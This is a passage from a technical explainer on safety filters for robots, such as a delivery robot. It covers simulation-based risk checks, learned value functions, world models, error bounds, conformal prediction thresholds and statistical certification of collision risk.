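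However, each simulated decision still takes 0.24 seconds, and the robot must act every 0.1 seconds. Doubtful decisions also tend to come in clusters. If a pedestrian walks beside the robot for 2 seconds, the predictor may send all 20 decisions to the simulator, which takes almost 5 seconds to process them. The backup policy could drive in the meantime, but the robot will have left the simulated state before the result arrives. Screening therefore works best on a computer that can finish a simulation within one step, where skipping simulations frees the processor for other tasks.

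Screening corrects false alarms but not missed collisions. The earlier predictor flags 95 per cent of dangerous actions and 5 per cent of safe ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, it sends about 51 of every 1,000 actions to the simulator. An accurate simulator clears the 50 or so false alarms, which reduces the override rate from about 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But the filter never simulates the 1 in 20 dangerous actions that the predictor fails to flag.

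The engineer can reduce these misses by setting a much lower threshold than a predictor working alone would need, because a false alarm now uses computing time instead of triggering an override. If a lower threshold flags 99.5 per cent of dangerous actions and 20 per cent of all actions, the average computing time rises to 56 per cent of real time and missed collisions fall by a factor of ten. The engineer can look for the remaining misses by simulating a random sample of cleared actions afterwards, but this takes many simulations, since even at the original threshold only about 1 cleared action in 19,000 is dangerous.

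Some screens cannot miss a collision. *Learning-Accelerated Narrow-Phase Collision Detection via Check Ordering for Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes a common one for checking contact between detailed shapes. The program first puts a simple box around each object. If two boxes do not overlap, the objects inside them cannot collide, so the program runs the slower check only on the remaining pairs. *NeuralSVCD for Efficient Swept Volume Collision Detection* (2025) also screens with simple geometry, using spheres, but a neural network gives the final result for the remaining pairs and can still miss a collision.

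The delivery robot could use a similar rule based on distance. In 2 seconds, the robot travels at most 2 metres, and a person walking at up to 2 m/s travels at most 4 metres. If we allow half a metre for their bodies, the robot cannot hit anyone in that time who starts more than 6.5 metres away. The rule can fail only if one of its assumptions is wrong, for example if someone runs or steps out of a doorway the robot cannot see into.

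### A short rollout with a learned value at its end

A short rollout saves time but misses collisions that happen after its last step. Knoedler and colleagues start from an exact relation for a deterministic environment: the worst violation under a backup policy is the worse of the worst violation during the rollout and the worst violation from its last state onwards. With positive margins for safe states and the proposed action as the first step, this becomes

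$$Q(s_0,a)=\min\left\{\min_{0\le t<K}h(s_t),\;V(s_K)\right\}$$

Here K is the number of simulated steps, h is the safety margin, and V is the safety value function under the backup policy. The paper's filter drops the second term, so it does not account for violations after the rollout ends. A trained network can estimate that term instead.

In the earlier wall example, the 15-step rollout ends 0.4 metres short of the wall with the vehicle still moving at 3 m/s. The vehicle needs another 0.9 metres to stop, so the correct value at the last state is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 metres. With this value, the filter rejects the action. If the network overestimated the value by more than 0.5 metres, the filter would accept the action.

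The length of the rollout determines how much of the error comes from the simulator and how much from the network. Suppose the network misjudges the remaining stopping distance by 10 per cent. Suppose also that the simulated position is wrong by 25 centimetres after 1 second of braking, and that this error grows with the square of time. Leaving aside errors in the simulated speed, the worst case for a vehicle braking from 10 m/s is:

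| Braking time simulated | Speed at the end | Distance still needed | Network error | Simulator error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 10 m | 1.00 m | 0 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m/s | 5.6 m | 0.56 m | 0.06 m | 0.62 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.50 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.5 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.06 m | 0.56 m | 0.62 m |
| 2 s | 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |

Combining a 1-second simulator rollout with the network's prediction halves the error of either method alone. A longer rollout makes the network's task easier because the vehicle has already slowed down. The best rollout length would increase with a more accurate simulator and decrease with a more accurate network.

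In a stochastic environment, the network at the end can be a risk predictor. The filter runs n short rollouts and calculates

$$\hat R_N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[C_i+(1-C_i)\,\hat P_{N-K}\!\left(s_K^{(i)}\right)\right]$$

where C_i is 1 if rollout i ends in a collision within K steps, and P̂ is the predicted risk for the remaining N − K steps. This is the same calculation that temporal-difference learning uses for its training labels. In the earlier three-step example, a filter that simulates only the first step needs a sixth as many rollouts for the same precision, and each is a third as long. But more rollouts cannot correct an error in the network's prediction.

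*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to keep a four-legged robot from stepping on or bumping into obstacles. Its filter simulates the planned footsteps with full physics. If it finds a collision, it searches for safer footsteps by simulating 512 candidate sequences in each of three rounds. Each rollout covers five footsteps, or about 150 physics steps, and a learned value function estimates what happens after that. The search updates the plan three times a second, while the walking policy runs 50 times a second on the latest plan, so the robot never has to wait for the simulator, but its plan may be a third of a second old.

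Their value function estimates the sum of later rewards instead of the smallest later margin, so a high reward can outweigh a small violation. To discourage this, the filter subtracts a large penalty for any contact with an obstacle during the rollout. In simulation, the robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode on average, even though the filter knew the exact position and shape of every obstacle. Two filters based on a simplified model of the robot resulted in more time steps with contact. The dynamic shielding method of Banerjee and colleagues avoids the problem by using its learned reward estimate only to choose among plans that have already passed a safety check.

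The network also has to recognise danger that is far off, because the rollout already covers what is nearby. Simulated tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that it should therefore be trained to predict many steps ahead.

### Physics for the robot and forecasts for its surroundings

A physics engine can calculate how a robot brakes but not where a pedestrian will decide to walk. The filter can therefore use physics to move the robot and a learned forecast to move the people and vehicles around it, checking for contact at each simulated step. The next-state risk network of Kiemel and colleagues used a one-step version of this approach.

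A forecast of a single path can hide the risk of collision. Suppose a pedestrian walking towards the robot is equally likely to move 1 metre to the left or 1 metre to the right of the corridor's centre. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of these positions, which is the centre, even though she will never be there. The table shows the collision risk for three robot paths, assuming contact occurs whenever the robot and the pedestrian pass within half a metre of each other. The last column is for a Gaussian forecast with the correct mean and standard deviation.

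| Robot's path | True risk | Risk from the average forecast | Risk from a Gaussian forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m left of centre | 50% | 0% | 24% |
| Centre | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 1 m right of centre | 50% | 0% | 24% |

With the average forecast, the filter ranks the two dangerous paths above the safe one. The Gaussian forecast reflects the amount of uncertainty, but the filter still ranks the paths in the wrong order. Simulating each possibility separately and weighting the results by probability solves this, as with the pedestrian's hidden intention in the corridor. The forecasting network must therefore output several paths with probabilities, and each rollout must follow one of them throughout.

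*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) combines forecasts of falling objects with a backup braking manoeuvre. A vision-language model, a network that processes images and text, examines the scene and predicts what might happen, such as the time interval in which a loose ceiling fixture may fall. A simple motion model then calculates the fall for up to 17 times in that interval. A filter draws a disc around the average predicted position, large enough to cover the object in every case, and adds a margin for forecasting errors. It allows only commands that keep the braking manoeuvre clear of the disc.

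The disc is more conservative than separate forecasts. For the pedestrian who moves left or right, it would cover both sides and the space between them. With half a metre added for contact, it would block a strip 3 metres wide, so a robot in a narrower corridor would have to stop even though the middle was safe.

In tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to avoid a falling ceiling fixture, a stack of blocks hit by a ball and a row of toppling dominoes. It avoided collisions in 149 of 150 episodes (99.3 per cent) when the filter used forecasts, but in only 43.3 per cent when the filter used the same braking manoeuvre and treated every object as stationary. In one run, the robot began to brake 2.9 seconds before the fixture came loose. An episode counted as safe even if the robot stopped for good, and the 150 episodes came from only 30 different physical situations. The added margin for forecasting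 errors made little difference here, since 148 episodes were safe without it.

The remaining errors come mainly from the forecasts. *Predictive Semantic Safety* assumes that objects move independently of the robot, which is reasonable for a ceiling fixture but not for a pedestrian who steps aside for it. The filter also represents the robot as a point that accelerates in a plane, so the simulation of the robot is approximate too.

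Better forecasts could improve the results in Kiemel and colleagues' human scene. A forecast that infers likely targets from the start of the hand's movement should give a result between the 72 seconds with a random target and the more than 2,000 seconds with the true one.

### A world model as the simulator

Some surroundings, such as wax melting in a pan, are hard to represent in a physics engine. A world model can learn to predict them from recordings. It typically compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Another network classifies latent states as safe or unsafe. The filter can run rollouts in the world model, or an engineer can use those rollouts to train a safety value function. The world model may need retraining when the surroundings change, as in the tests by Knoedler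 and colleagues.

Each prediction is the input for the next, so errors compound. If every step adds an error of ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the error after N steps is

$$e_N=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^N-1}{L-1}$$

With ε = 1 centimetre and L = 1.1, the error is 6 centimetres after 5 steps, 16 after 10 and 57 after 20. In practice it can grow faster, because the predicted states gradually stop resembling the training data.

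For this reason, Thomas and colleagues used rollouts of only 10 steps in their 2022 method, safe model-based policy optimisation. The method does not filter actions. Instead, it trains the task policy partly on rollouts in a learned model and gives a penalty of C at every step after a safety violation. If the violation follows within H* steps once it has become unavoidable, the penalty has to satisfy

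$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 if H* is 10 and 1.73 if H* is 100. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the agent can collect more reward before the violation.

The safety proof requires the model to predict a set of next states that always includes the true one, and it uses the worst state in that set. Thomas and colleagues used the average over several models in their experiments instead, because planning for the worst case was too cautious and hampered exploration. The proof therefore does not cover the version they tested.

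Later methods deal with uncertainty more directly by treating situations the model predicts poorly as unsafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trains a safety value function entirely on a world model's rollouts and includes the model's uncertainty in the safety margin. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter to avoid both failures and states where an ensemble of models disagrees. The robot collects new data with this filter in place, the engineers retrain the models, and the next filter can allow more actions. Eisele and colleagues report at least 100 times fewer failures during training than with established methods in two simulated tasks, walking and balancing a pole on a cart. They note that the filter's safety depends on how accurate the model is where the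 ensemble agrees.

A world model can also miss a hazard because the sensors do not show it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this with a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. In the other, it tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. For each task, they trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on those images plus data from a second sensor.

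| Task | Second sensor | Result with camera only | Result with both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating wax | infrared camera | failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials | lifted it in all 20 trials |
| Pouring rice | touch sensor in the gripper | predicted a spill risk below 20% for over half of the movements that caused spills | did so for only one such movement |

In the wax task, an ordinary camera cannot measure the wax's temperature, so the model cannot reliably tell whether the current state is safe. The ordinary camera removed an estimated 22 per cent of the uncertainty about safety, while the infrared camera removed 80 per cent. The gap looked much smaller when measured by a simple classifier's accuracy, which was 87 per cent with the ordinary camera and 97 per cent with the infrared one. In the rice task, the ordinary camera removed an estimated 96 per cent of the uncertainty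 because it clearly showed spills once they had happened, but it could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full.

The camera-only wax filter intervened, but usually with the wrong action. Its world model often predicted overheating where there was none, and in one example it predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. In another simulation, a vehicle drove on a hot surface, and heat damage became visible only after it had left. The camera-only backup policy therefore learned to stay on the surface, which kept damage out of the images but did not prevent the overheating.

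Collisions can be hidden in the same ways. A glass door that the camera cannot detect is like the hot wax, because the robot cannot tell how close it is to danger. A pedestrian who has decided to turn but has not yet moved is like the full bottle, because the danger may become visible too late.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy partly solved each problem. For the wax, they trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, so the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. With the new filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often earlier than necessary because it still could not measure the temperature.

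For the rice, conformal prediction set the filter's threshold from past errors to limit missed spills to about 12 per cent. The filter stopped any movement with a predicted risk of at least 2 per cent when it used the camera alone, or 24 per cent when it used both sensors. With a full bottle, both versions spilled rice in 14 per cent of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed 18 per cent of the harmless pouring movements, while the filter with both sensors allowed 60 per cent. A stricter threshold can therefore make up for a missing sensor, but only by stopping many safe actions.

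### Choosing a combination

The best choice depends mainly on which part of the problem the engineer can model accurately and how much time the robot has for each decision.

| Combination | Suitable conditions | Unsuitable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor screens, simulation checks the rest | Most actions are clearly safe, and one check fits within a decision step | Danger lasts for many steps in a row, or rare hazards are missing from the predictor's tests |
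| Short rollout with a learned value | The simulator is accurate for a second or so, but danger may come later | The backup policy or the surroundings change often, so the network needs frequent retraining |
| Physics for the robot, forecasts for its surroundings | The robot's motion is well understood, and recordings show how people and vehicles move | People react strongly to the robot, or the forecast gives only one average path |
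| World model as the simulator | Physics is hard to specify, and the sensors show the hazard early enough | The hazard is hidden from the sensors, or the filter has to look many steps ahead |

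## How errors in the estimate carry into a safety guarantee

All of these combinations leave some error in the risk estimate. To turn the estimate into a guarantee, an engineer needs a limit on the error in a single decision and a way to add up the remaining risk over the tens of thousands of decisions the delivery robot makes in an hour.

### Errors in a stochastic simulator

A simulator of a stochastic environment is accurate if every outcome is about as likely in the simulator as in reality. The usual measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's simulated and real probabilities. If the distance is 0.01, an event with a real probability of 5 per cent has a simulated probability between 4 and 6 per cent.

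Let d be the largest distance for a single step, in any state. Imagine that the simulator and the real world run side by side from the same state. Their distributions agree on all but a share d of the probability, so we can pair their outcomes in such a way that they differ in the first step with probability at most d. As long as they have not differed, the same is true of the next step. They therefore still match after N steps with probability at least (1 − d)^N, and two matching runs either both contain a collision or both contain none. This gives

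$$|\hat R_N-R_N|\le 1-(1-d)^N\le Nd$$

With d = 0.01 and N = 20, the simple limit Nd is 0.2 and the tighter limit is 0.18. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) derives the same linear growth as Nd by induction. The tighter limit follows from a proof by Lobel and Parr (2024) in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They track how much the two distributions still overlap, so their limit never exceeds 1. At this value of d, Nd exceeds 1 after 100 steps and becomes meaningless as a limit on probability.

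No tighter bound is possible from d alone. If the simulator never produces a collision and the real world has a 1 per cent chance of one at every step, the error after 20 steps is about 18 per cent. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how engineers train simulators, because a better proof would not help.

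For the corridor, this limit is too wide to be useful. An estimate of 0.04 would mean only that the true risk is between 0 and 0.22, while the threshold is 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.01 would require a d of about 0.0005. The engineer would need about 6,000 independent recorded steps, all from the same situation, even to show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.05 per cent of steps contain pedestrian behaviour the simulator never produces.

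Comparing whole futures can give a much smaller limit on the error in the risk estimate than adding up the error at each step. In the earlier example, 3 per cent of real pedestrians turned into the robot, compared with 1 per cent in the simulator. The total variation distance between the real and simulated futures is 0.02, which is exactly the difference between the true risk of 0.06 and the estimate of 0.04. The step-by-step limit is larger because it allows for a new error at every step, whereas this simulator has only one error, in the pedestrian's intention.

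### Errors in a deterministic simulator

Total variation does not work for deterministic simulators. If the simulator places the robot at 1.000 metres and the real robot is at 1.001 metres, the two distributions do not overlap, so d is 1. The engineer has to measure the error as a physical distance instead.

Let m_t be the largest possible distance between the simulated and the real position after t steps. Two things contribute to the error after the next step. The simulator makes a new mistake of at most ε, and it starts the step from a position that is already wrong by up to m_t. If one step can enlarge an existing difference by a factor of at most L, then

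$$m_{t+1}\le L\,m_t+\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad m_N\le L^N m_0+\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{N-1})$$

When L is not 1, the sum in brackets is (L^N − 1)/(L − 1), the expression used earlier for world models. If the mistake per step is 1 millimetre, L is 1.1 and the starting position is exact, the error after 20 steps is at most 57 millimetres. The last column below shows how much a starting error of 10 millimetres would add.

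| Factor L | Error after 20 steps from 1 mm per step | Added by a 10 mm starting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 mm | 1 mm |
| 1.0 | 20 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.1 | 57 mm | 67 mm |
| 1.2 | 187 mm | 383 mm |

The filter can allow for this error by enlarging the obstacles. If the simulated robot stays more than 57 millimetres away from every obstacle, the real robot cannot touch one during those 20 steps. A margin that grows with m_t, from 1 millimetre at the first step to 57 at the last, gives the same protection with fewer overrides. The filter also has to shrink the region of safe final states by 57 millimetres, and add any error in the obstacles' predicted positions to the margin. Strictly, the distance must include speed and heading as well as position, because a small error in speed causes a growing error in position.

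A backup policy that steers back towards its planned path, like Li and Bastani's, can bring L below 1. The error then stays small however long the rollout is. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 millimetres.

### From one decision to a whole run

A small risk at each decision can add up to a large one. To see how, let V(s) be the probability that the robot ever collides if the backup policy drives from state s onwards. In this section, V means this probability, not the safety margin it stood for earlier. Once a collision has happened, V is 1.

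The probability of a collision by step T cannot exceed the average value of V at that step, because V is 1 in every run that has already had a collision. Tracking how V changes on average from one step to the next is therefore enough to bound this probability.

If the filter overrides the task policy, the backup policy acts, and V already includes everything the backup policy may do. On average, V does not change. If the filter accepts the proposed action, the average value of V after the step is the true risk of that action. The estimated risk was at most the threshold c. If the filter never underestimates the risk of an accepted action by more than e, the true risk is at most c + e, so V rises by at most c + e. Adding up the steps gives

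$$\Pr(\text{collision})\le V(s_0)+\mathbb{E}[A]\,(c+e)$$

where s₀ is the starting state and 𝔼[A] is the expected number of accepted actions.

At ten decisions a second, the delivery robot may accept 36,000 actions an hour. Even if V(s₀) is zero, keeping the hourly collision probability below 1 per cent requires c + e to be less than 0.01/36,000, or about 0.00000028. With the corridor threshold of 0.05, the bound passes 100 per cent after 20 accepted actions, or 2 seconds.

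Neither of the two basic methods comes close to meeting this requirement. The zero-collision bound requires about 10.8 million collision-free rollouts per decision to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is at most 0.00000028. A stochastic simulator would need a d below about 0.000000014, even if the backup policy always reached a safe stop within 20 steps.

The derivation also requires an unlimited horizon. With a horizon of N steps, the filter looks one step further into the future at each decision, and no earlier estimate included the risk in that last step. Let g be the largest probability that a run avoids a collision for N steps and then has one at the next, either with the backup policy in control throughout or after one proposed action. The bound for a run of T steps becomes

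$$\Pr(\text{collision})\le V_N(s_0)+\mathbb{E}[A]\,(c+e)+T\,g$$

where V_N counts only collisions within N steps. The last term grows at every step, including those with an override. In the wall example, the 15-step check missed a crash that came less than two steps after the rollout ended. An engineer can remove the term by counting every rollout that does not reach a safe final state as a collision.

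An exact deterministic check accepts an action only if the risk is zero, and it makes no errors, so c and e are both zero. If the robot starts in a recoverable state, V(s₀) is also zero, and the bound stays at zero for a run of any length, as the induction proof established.

Such a guarantee is sometimes possible even when the environment is random. Oh and colleagues prove that with a perfect filter, the agent stays safe throughout training, whichever task policies the learning algorithm tries. The filter accepts an action only if every possible outcome leaves the agent able to stay safe. The delivery robot might have such actions if pedestrians could never walk faster than 2 m/s, but not if one could always step straight into its path. The theorem also requires every training run to start in a safe state and the environment's probabilities to stay the same.

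### Counting only the added risk

The whole-run bound is loose because it counts the same danger repeatedly. Suppose a pedestrian walks beside the robot for 2 seconds, and at each of the 20 decisions, the proposed action and the backup policy's action both have a risk of 0.04. Accepting the proposed action adds nothing to the risk the robot already faces, but the bound adds 0.04 each time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) avoids this with a method named SAILR, whose filter overrides the task policy only if its action is riskier than the backup policy's by more than η. If the backup policy has a risk of 0.30 and the proposed action has a risk of 0.28, a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.05 would switch to the more dangerous option, while SAILR would allow the proposed action.

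Their guarantee has nearly the same form as the whole-run bound:

$$\text{collision risk}\le \hat V(s_0)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy at the start. The number σ limits how inconsistent the risk estimates at successive steps can be in the dangerous direction. The risk on the left is an average over runs of different lengths, and the discount factor γ sets their mean length at about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With exact estimates and η = 0, the filtered agent is at least as safe as the backup policy alone, whatever actions the task policy proposes.

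For runs of 36,000 steps, however, σ + η again has to stay below 0.00000028 to add less than 1 per cent. If the estimates come from an approximation of a consistent risk function, σ can be almost twice the approximation's largest error, so every estimate has to be accurate to within about 0.00000014. Comparing actions reduces unnecessary overrides and avoids counting the backup policy's own risk again, but long runs still require extremely accurate estimates.

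SAILR also offers a safety guarantee for running the agent without the filter. During training, each override counts as the end of the run for the agent and carries a penalty. If the agent learns a policy close to the best possible one for this modified task, that policy is almost as safe on its own as the backup policy. Engineers can't easily confirm that a neural network is that close. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues report that SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as standard methods.

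Control theorists have derived related bounds from supermartingales, quantities that do not rise on average from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at 0.01 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 1. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) constructs a supermartingale from the safety margin to bound the probability of leaving the safe region within a given number of steps. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) uses Freedman's inequality instead, and notes that the resulting bounds may not be tight.

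### Why a small average error is not enough

In the whole-run bound, e is the largest underestimate of risk among the accepted actions. Tests of a predictor usually measure its average error, which can be tiny even when e is large.

Suppose the delivery robot can save time by squeezing between a pedestrian and the wall. The true collision risk is 0.10, but the predictor outputs 0.02. In the test data, only 1 decision in 10,000 is a squeeze and all the other predictions are exact, so the average error is 0.000008. The filter allows squeezing, which earns more reward, so the task policy learns to do it more often. If the robot squeezes in 1 decision out of 100, it does so about 360 times an hour instead of about four, and the average error is 100 times as large even though the predictor has not changed.

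Overestimates do not offset underestimates, because the filter replaces any harmless action that the predictor rates as too risky, and the task policy may learn to stop proposing it. Underestimates therefore become more common among the actions that the robot carries out.

Sampling error can have the same effect even when the estimate is correct on average. With a threshold of 0.05 and 100 rollouts per decision, the filter wrongly accepts an action with a true risk of 0.10 about 6 per cent of the time. If the task policy proposes that action at every step for 2 seconds while the situation stays the same, the filter has about a 70 per cent chance of accepting it at least once. A task policy that keeps proposing a dangerous action can therefore get it past the filter without having learned anything about the filter's errors.

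A new policy also takes the robot to new states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulator bound that averages the total variation distance over the states and actions the policy reaches in the model. This average is easier to keep small than the worst case, but it is specific to one policy. A risk network's average error can therefore grow when the task policy changes, even if the network's labels depend only on the backup policy.

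A backup policy trained in an inaccurate simulator may also learn to rely on manoeuvres that work only there. Lobel and Parr's argument about policies trained in a wrong model applies here too, so the real risk under the trained policy exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most twice the simulator bound. For 20 steps with d = 0.01, the simulator bound is 18 percentage points, so the excess is at most 36.

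### Thresholds from conformal prediction

Engineers rarely have a worst-case limit on a neural network's error, so many accept a limit that holds in a chosen share of cases. Conformal prediction derives such a limit from recorded cases. It works for any network, accurate or not, and for any data distribution. Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the recorded cases and the next one are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent cases from the same conditions meet this assumption.

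For example, suppose an engineer wants the filter to catch at least 95 per cent of dangerous actions. She collects 99 of them, each from a separate run, and sorts them by predicted risk. A new dangerous action from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in this ranking. With n recorded cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the predicted risk of the case with rank

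$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the highest and rounding up. Here k is 95, which is the fifth lowest prediction. If the five lowest are 0.004, 0.009, 0.013, 0.018 and 0.022, the filter should override any action with a predicted risk of 0.022 or more. A new dangerous action falls below this threshold only if it lands in one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

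A miss rate of 1 per cent would require a threshold of 0.004. For 0.1 per cent, the engineer would need at least 999 cases, because the formula gives a rank of 100 and there are only 99 cases. Kim and colleagues limited missed spills in the rice-pouring task with the same kind of calibration.

The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the engineer might have collected. The true miss rate for her set may be higher or lower. It exceeds 9 per cent for about one set in 20, and it varies less with larger sets.

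Collision risk can be high even when the miss rate is low. If a robot makes 10 decisions a second and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, it faces 36 dangerous decisions an hour, and a filter with a 5% miss rate misses 1.8 of them on average. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies the method where nobody has written down what counts as unsafe. A person watches a robot's policy, often in simulation, and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The warning system stores the states at which these runs stopped and raises an alarm when the robot comes within a certain distance of one of them. Conformal prediction sets that distance.

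Many versions of conformal prediction require separate data for this step, but Feldman and colleagues prove that their system can reuse the stored states. This matters when failures are scarce, because the number of unsafe runs limits how low a miss rate the ranking argument can support. With 25 unsafe runs, the lowest is 1 in 26, or about 4 per cent. The team tested the approach in 30 flights of a small drone across six navigation tasks and reports that it made the original controller safer.

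The guarantee applies to failures of the policy that the person watched, when that policy starts from similar states. If an alarm triggers a backup mode, the robot follows a different policy from then on, and its remaining failures may occur where the original policy never failed.

Conformal prediction can also set the margins around moving obstacles. In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, Yang, Lee and Han (2025) compare predicted paths with recorded ones to calculate a radius around each predicted position. To cover a whole horizon, they divide the permitted error by the number of steps. For a total of 5 per cent over 20 steps, each radius may fail in only 0.25 per cent of cases, which requires at least 399 recorded paths. Covering three pedestrians together means dividing the permitted error by three as well, which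 raises the minimum to 1,199 paths.

To save computing time, Yang and colleagues' planner uses accurate but slow predictors for the obstacles most likely to cause a collision and fast ones for the rest, each with its own radii. It ignores obstacles with a negligible estimated risk, so the guarantee does not cover them. The method also assumes that obstacles do not react to the robot. The 5 per cent applies to a single plan. Because the robot makes a new plan at every step, the guarantee does not limit the risk over an hour.

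### An ensemble of calibrated filters

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrated a learned filter and then tested the complete system. Their simulated car overtakes a slower vehicle while another approaches in the opposite lane. A simple hand-designed controller drives the car without avoiding either vehicle. Five separately trained networks each provide a safety value function and a backup policy.

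A learned safety value may overstate the margin that its backup policy can achieve. To measure this, they took 10,000 states from separate runs, let the backup policy drive from each in the simulator, and compared the margin it achieved, V*, with the network's prediction, V_θ:

$$s_i=\max\{0,\;V_\theta(x_i)-V^*(x_i)\},\qquad V_{\text{low}}(x)=V_\theta(x)-\hat q$$

s_i is the overstatement in state x_i, and q̂ is the conformal cut-off of the s_i. With a permitted error of 6 per cent, q̂ is the 9,401st smallest of the 10,000 values. The filter accepts an action if V_low is positive in the predicted next state.

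In the ensemble, the filter accepts an action if any of the five networks has a positive V_low. Otherwise, the backup policy of the network with the highest V_low takes over. One version repeats this choice at every step, and the other keeps the same backup policy until the danger has passed. A violation means a collision or leaving the road.

| Filter | Correction q̂ | Violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
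| None | – | 23 |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Ensemble, choosing at every step | – | 2 |
| Ensemble, keeping its choice | – | 3 |

The ensemble's violation rate was 4 per cent, compared with an average of about 8 per cent for the single networks and 2 per cent for the best one. With 50 runs each, chance could explain both differences. It is clearer that including the poor network 2 did not ruin the ensemble. An engineer who does not know in advance which network will turn out badly may value this tolerance of a poor network more than a small gain over the best network.

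Network 2 had the largest correction, so its filter was the most cautious relative to its own predictions, but that filter caused the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues think it handed control to the backup policy too early. The backup policy had trained mostly on states in which the simple controller was about to cause an accident, and it behaved unpredictably when it took over further from one. Lowering the permitted error did not consistently reduce violations across the settings they tried, though they note that the number of runs was small.

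This also broke the calibration's assumption that the calibration states are exchangeable with those the car encounters later, as the paper acknowledges. The 10,000 calibration states came from runs in which the filter intervened when V_θ fell to zero. The finished filter intervenes earlier, when V_low falls to zero, which leads the car into different states.

The rule for combining networks weakens the individual guarantees further. Each V_low may be too high in 6 per cent of cases, and one overestimate is enough for the ensemble to accept an action. If the five networks failed in different cases, this could happen up to 30 per cent of the time. Wagener and colleagues' worst-case guarantee does not have this problem. They prove that when a filter uses the lowest of several risk estimates, each with its own backup policy, the error limit is the largest of the individual limits, not their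 sum.

### Certifying the complete system

Because of these problems, Tabbara and colleagues add a second stage that does not depend on the networks' accuracy. They fix the whole system, run it from N randomly chosen starting states and count the runs with a violation, k. They describe the probability that a new run will be safe by the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(N-k,\;k+1)$$

For 2 violations in 50 runs, this distribution has a mean of 94 per cent and a 5th percentile of about 88 per cent. An engineer could therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 88 per cent of runs are safe. With no violations, the calculation reduces to the zero-collision bound used for rollouts.

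Ordinary conformal prediction requires setting the permitted error before counting the violations, but their proof sets it afterwards. The claim is still valid without their proof, because the 88 per cent is also the Clopper–Pearson limit, the standard lower confidence limit for a success rate.

Testing the complete system can support a claim that the whole-run bound cannot. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of hour-long runs end in a collision, the engineer needs 299 such runs with no collisions. This takes a lot of testing but is possible, particularly in simulation. The whole-run bound is far stricter because it must hold for any task policy, including one that exploits the predictor's worst mistakes, whereas the test covers only one policy.

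A test in a simulator also has to allow for the simulator's errors. The engineer can apply the total variation bound to the whole run, but the bound grows with the number of steps, and an hour has 36,000. Even if each step is off by at most one in a million, the real collision probability could be 3.5 percentage points higher than the simulated one. A convincing certificate therefore needs some runs on the real robot, or a comparison of whole simulated runs with real ones.

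The test runs must also be new, separate from those used to choose the threshold. Suppose an engineer tries ten thresholds, each on its own set of runs, and certifies the best one using those same results. If every threshold in fact failed slightly too often and had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, at least one of the ten would pass about 40 per cent of the time.

### When a guarantee stops applying

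The guarantees differ most in what happens when the task policy changes, which for a learning agent is all the time.

| Guarantee | What it covers | After a change of task policy | After a change in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact deterministic check, with margins for position error | Every step from a safe start | Still holds | Holds only if the limits on the simulator's error still hold |
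| Whole-run bound | Any collision during a run of a given length | Holds if e covers every action the filter might accept | Needs a new e |
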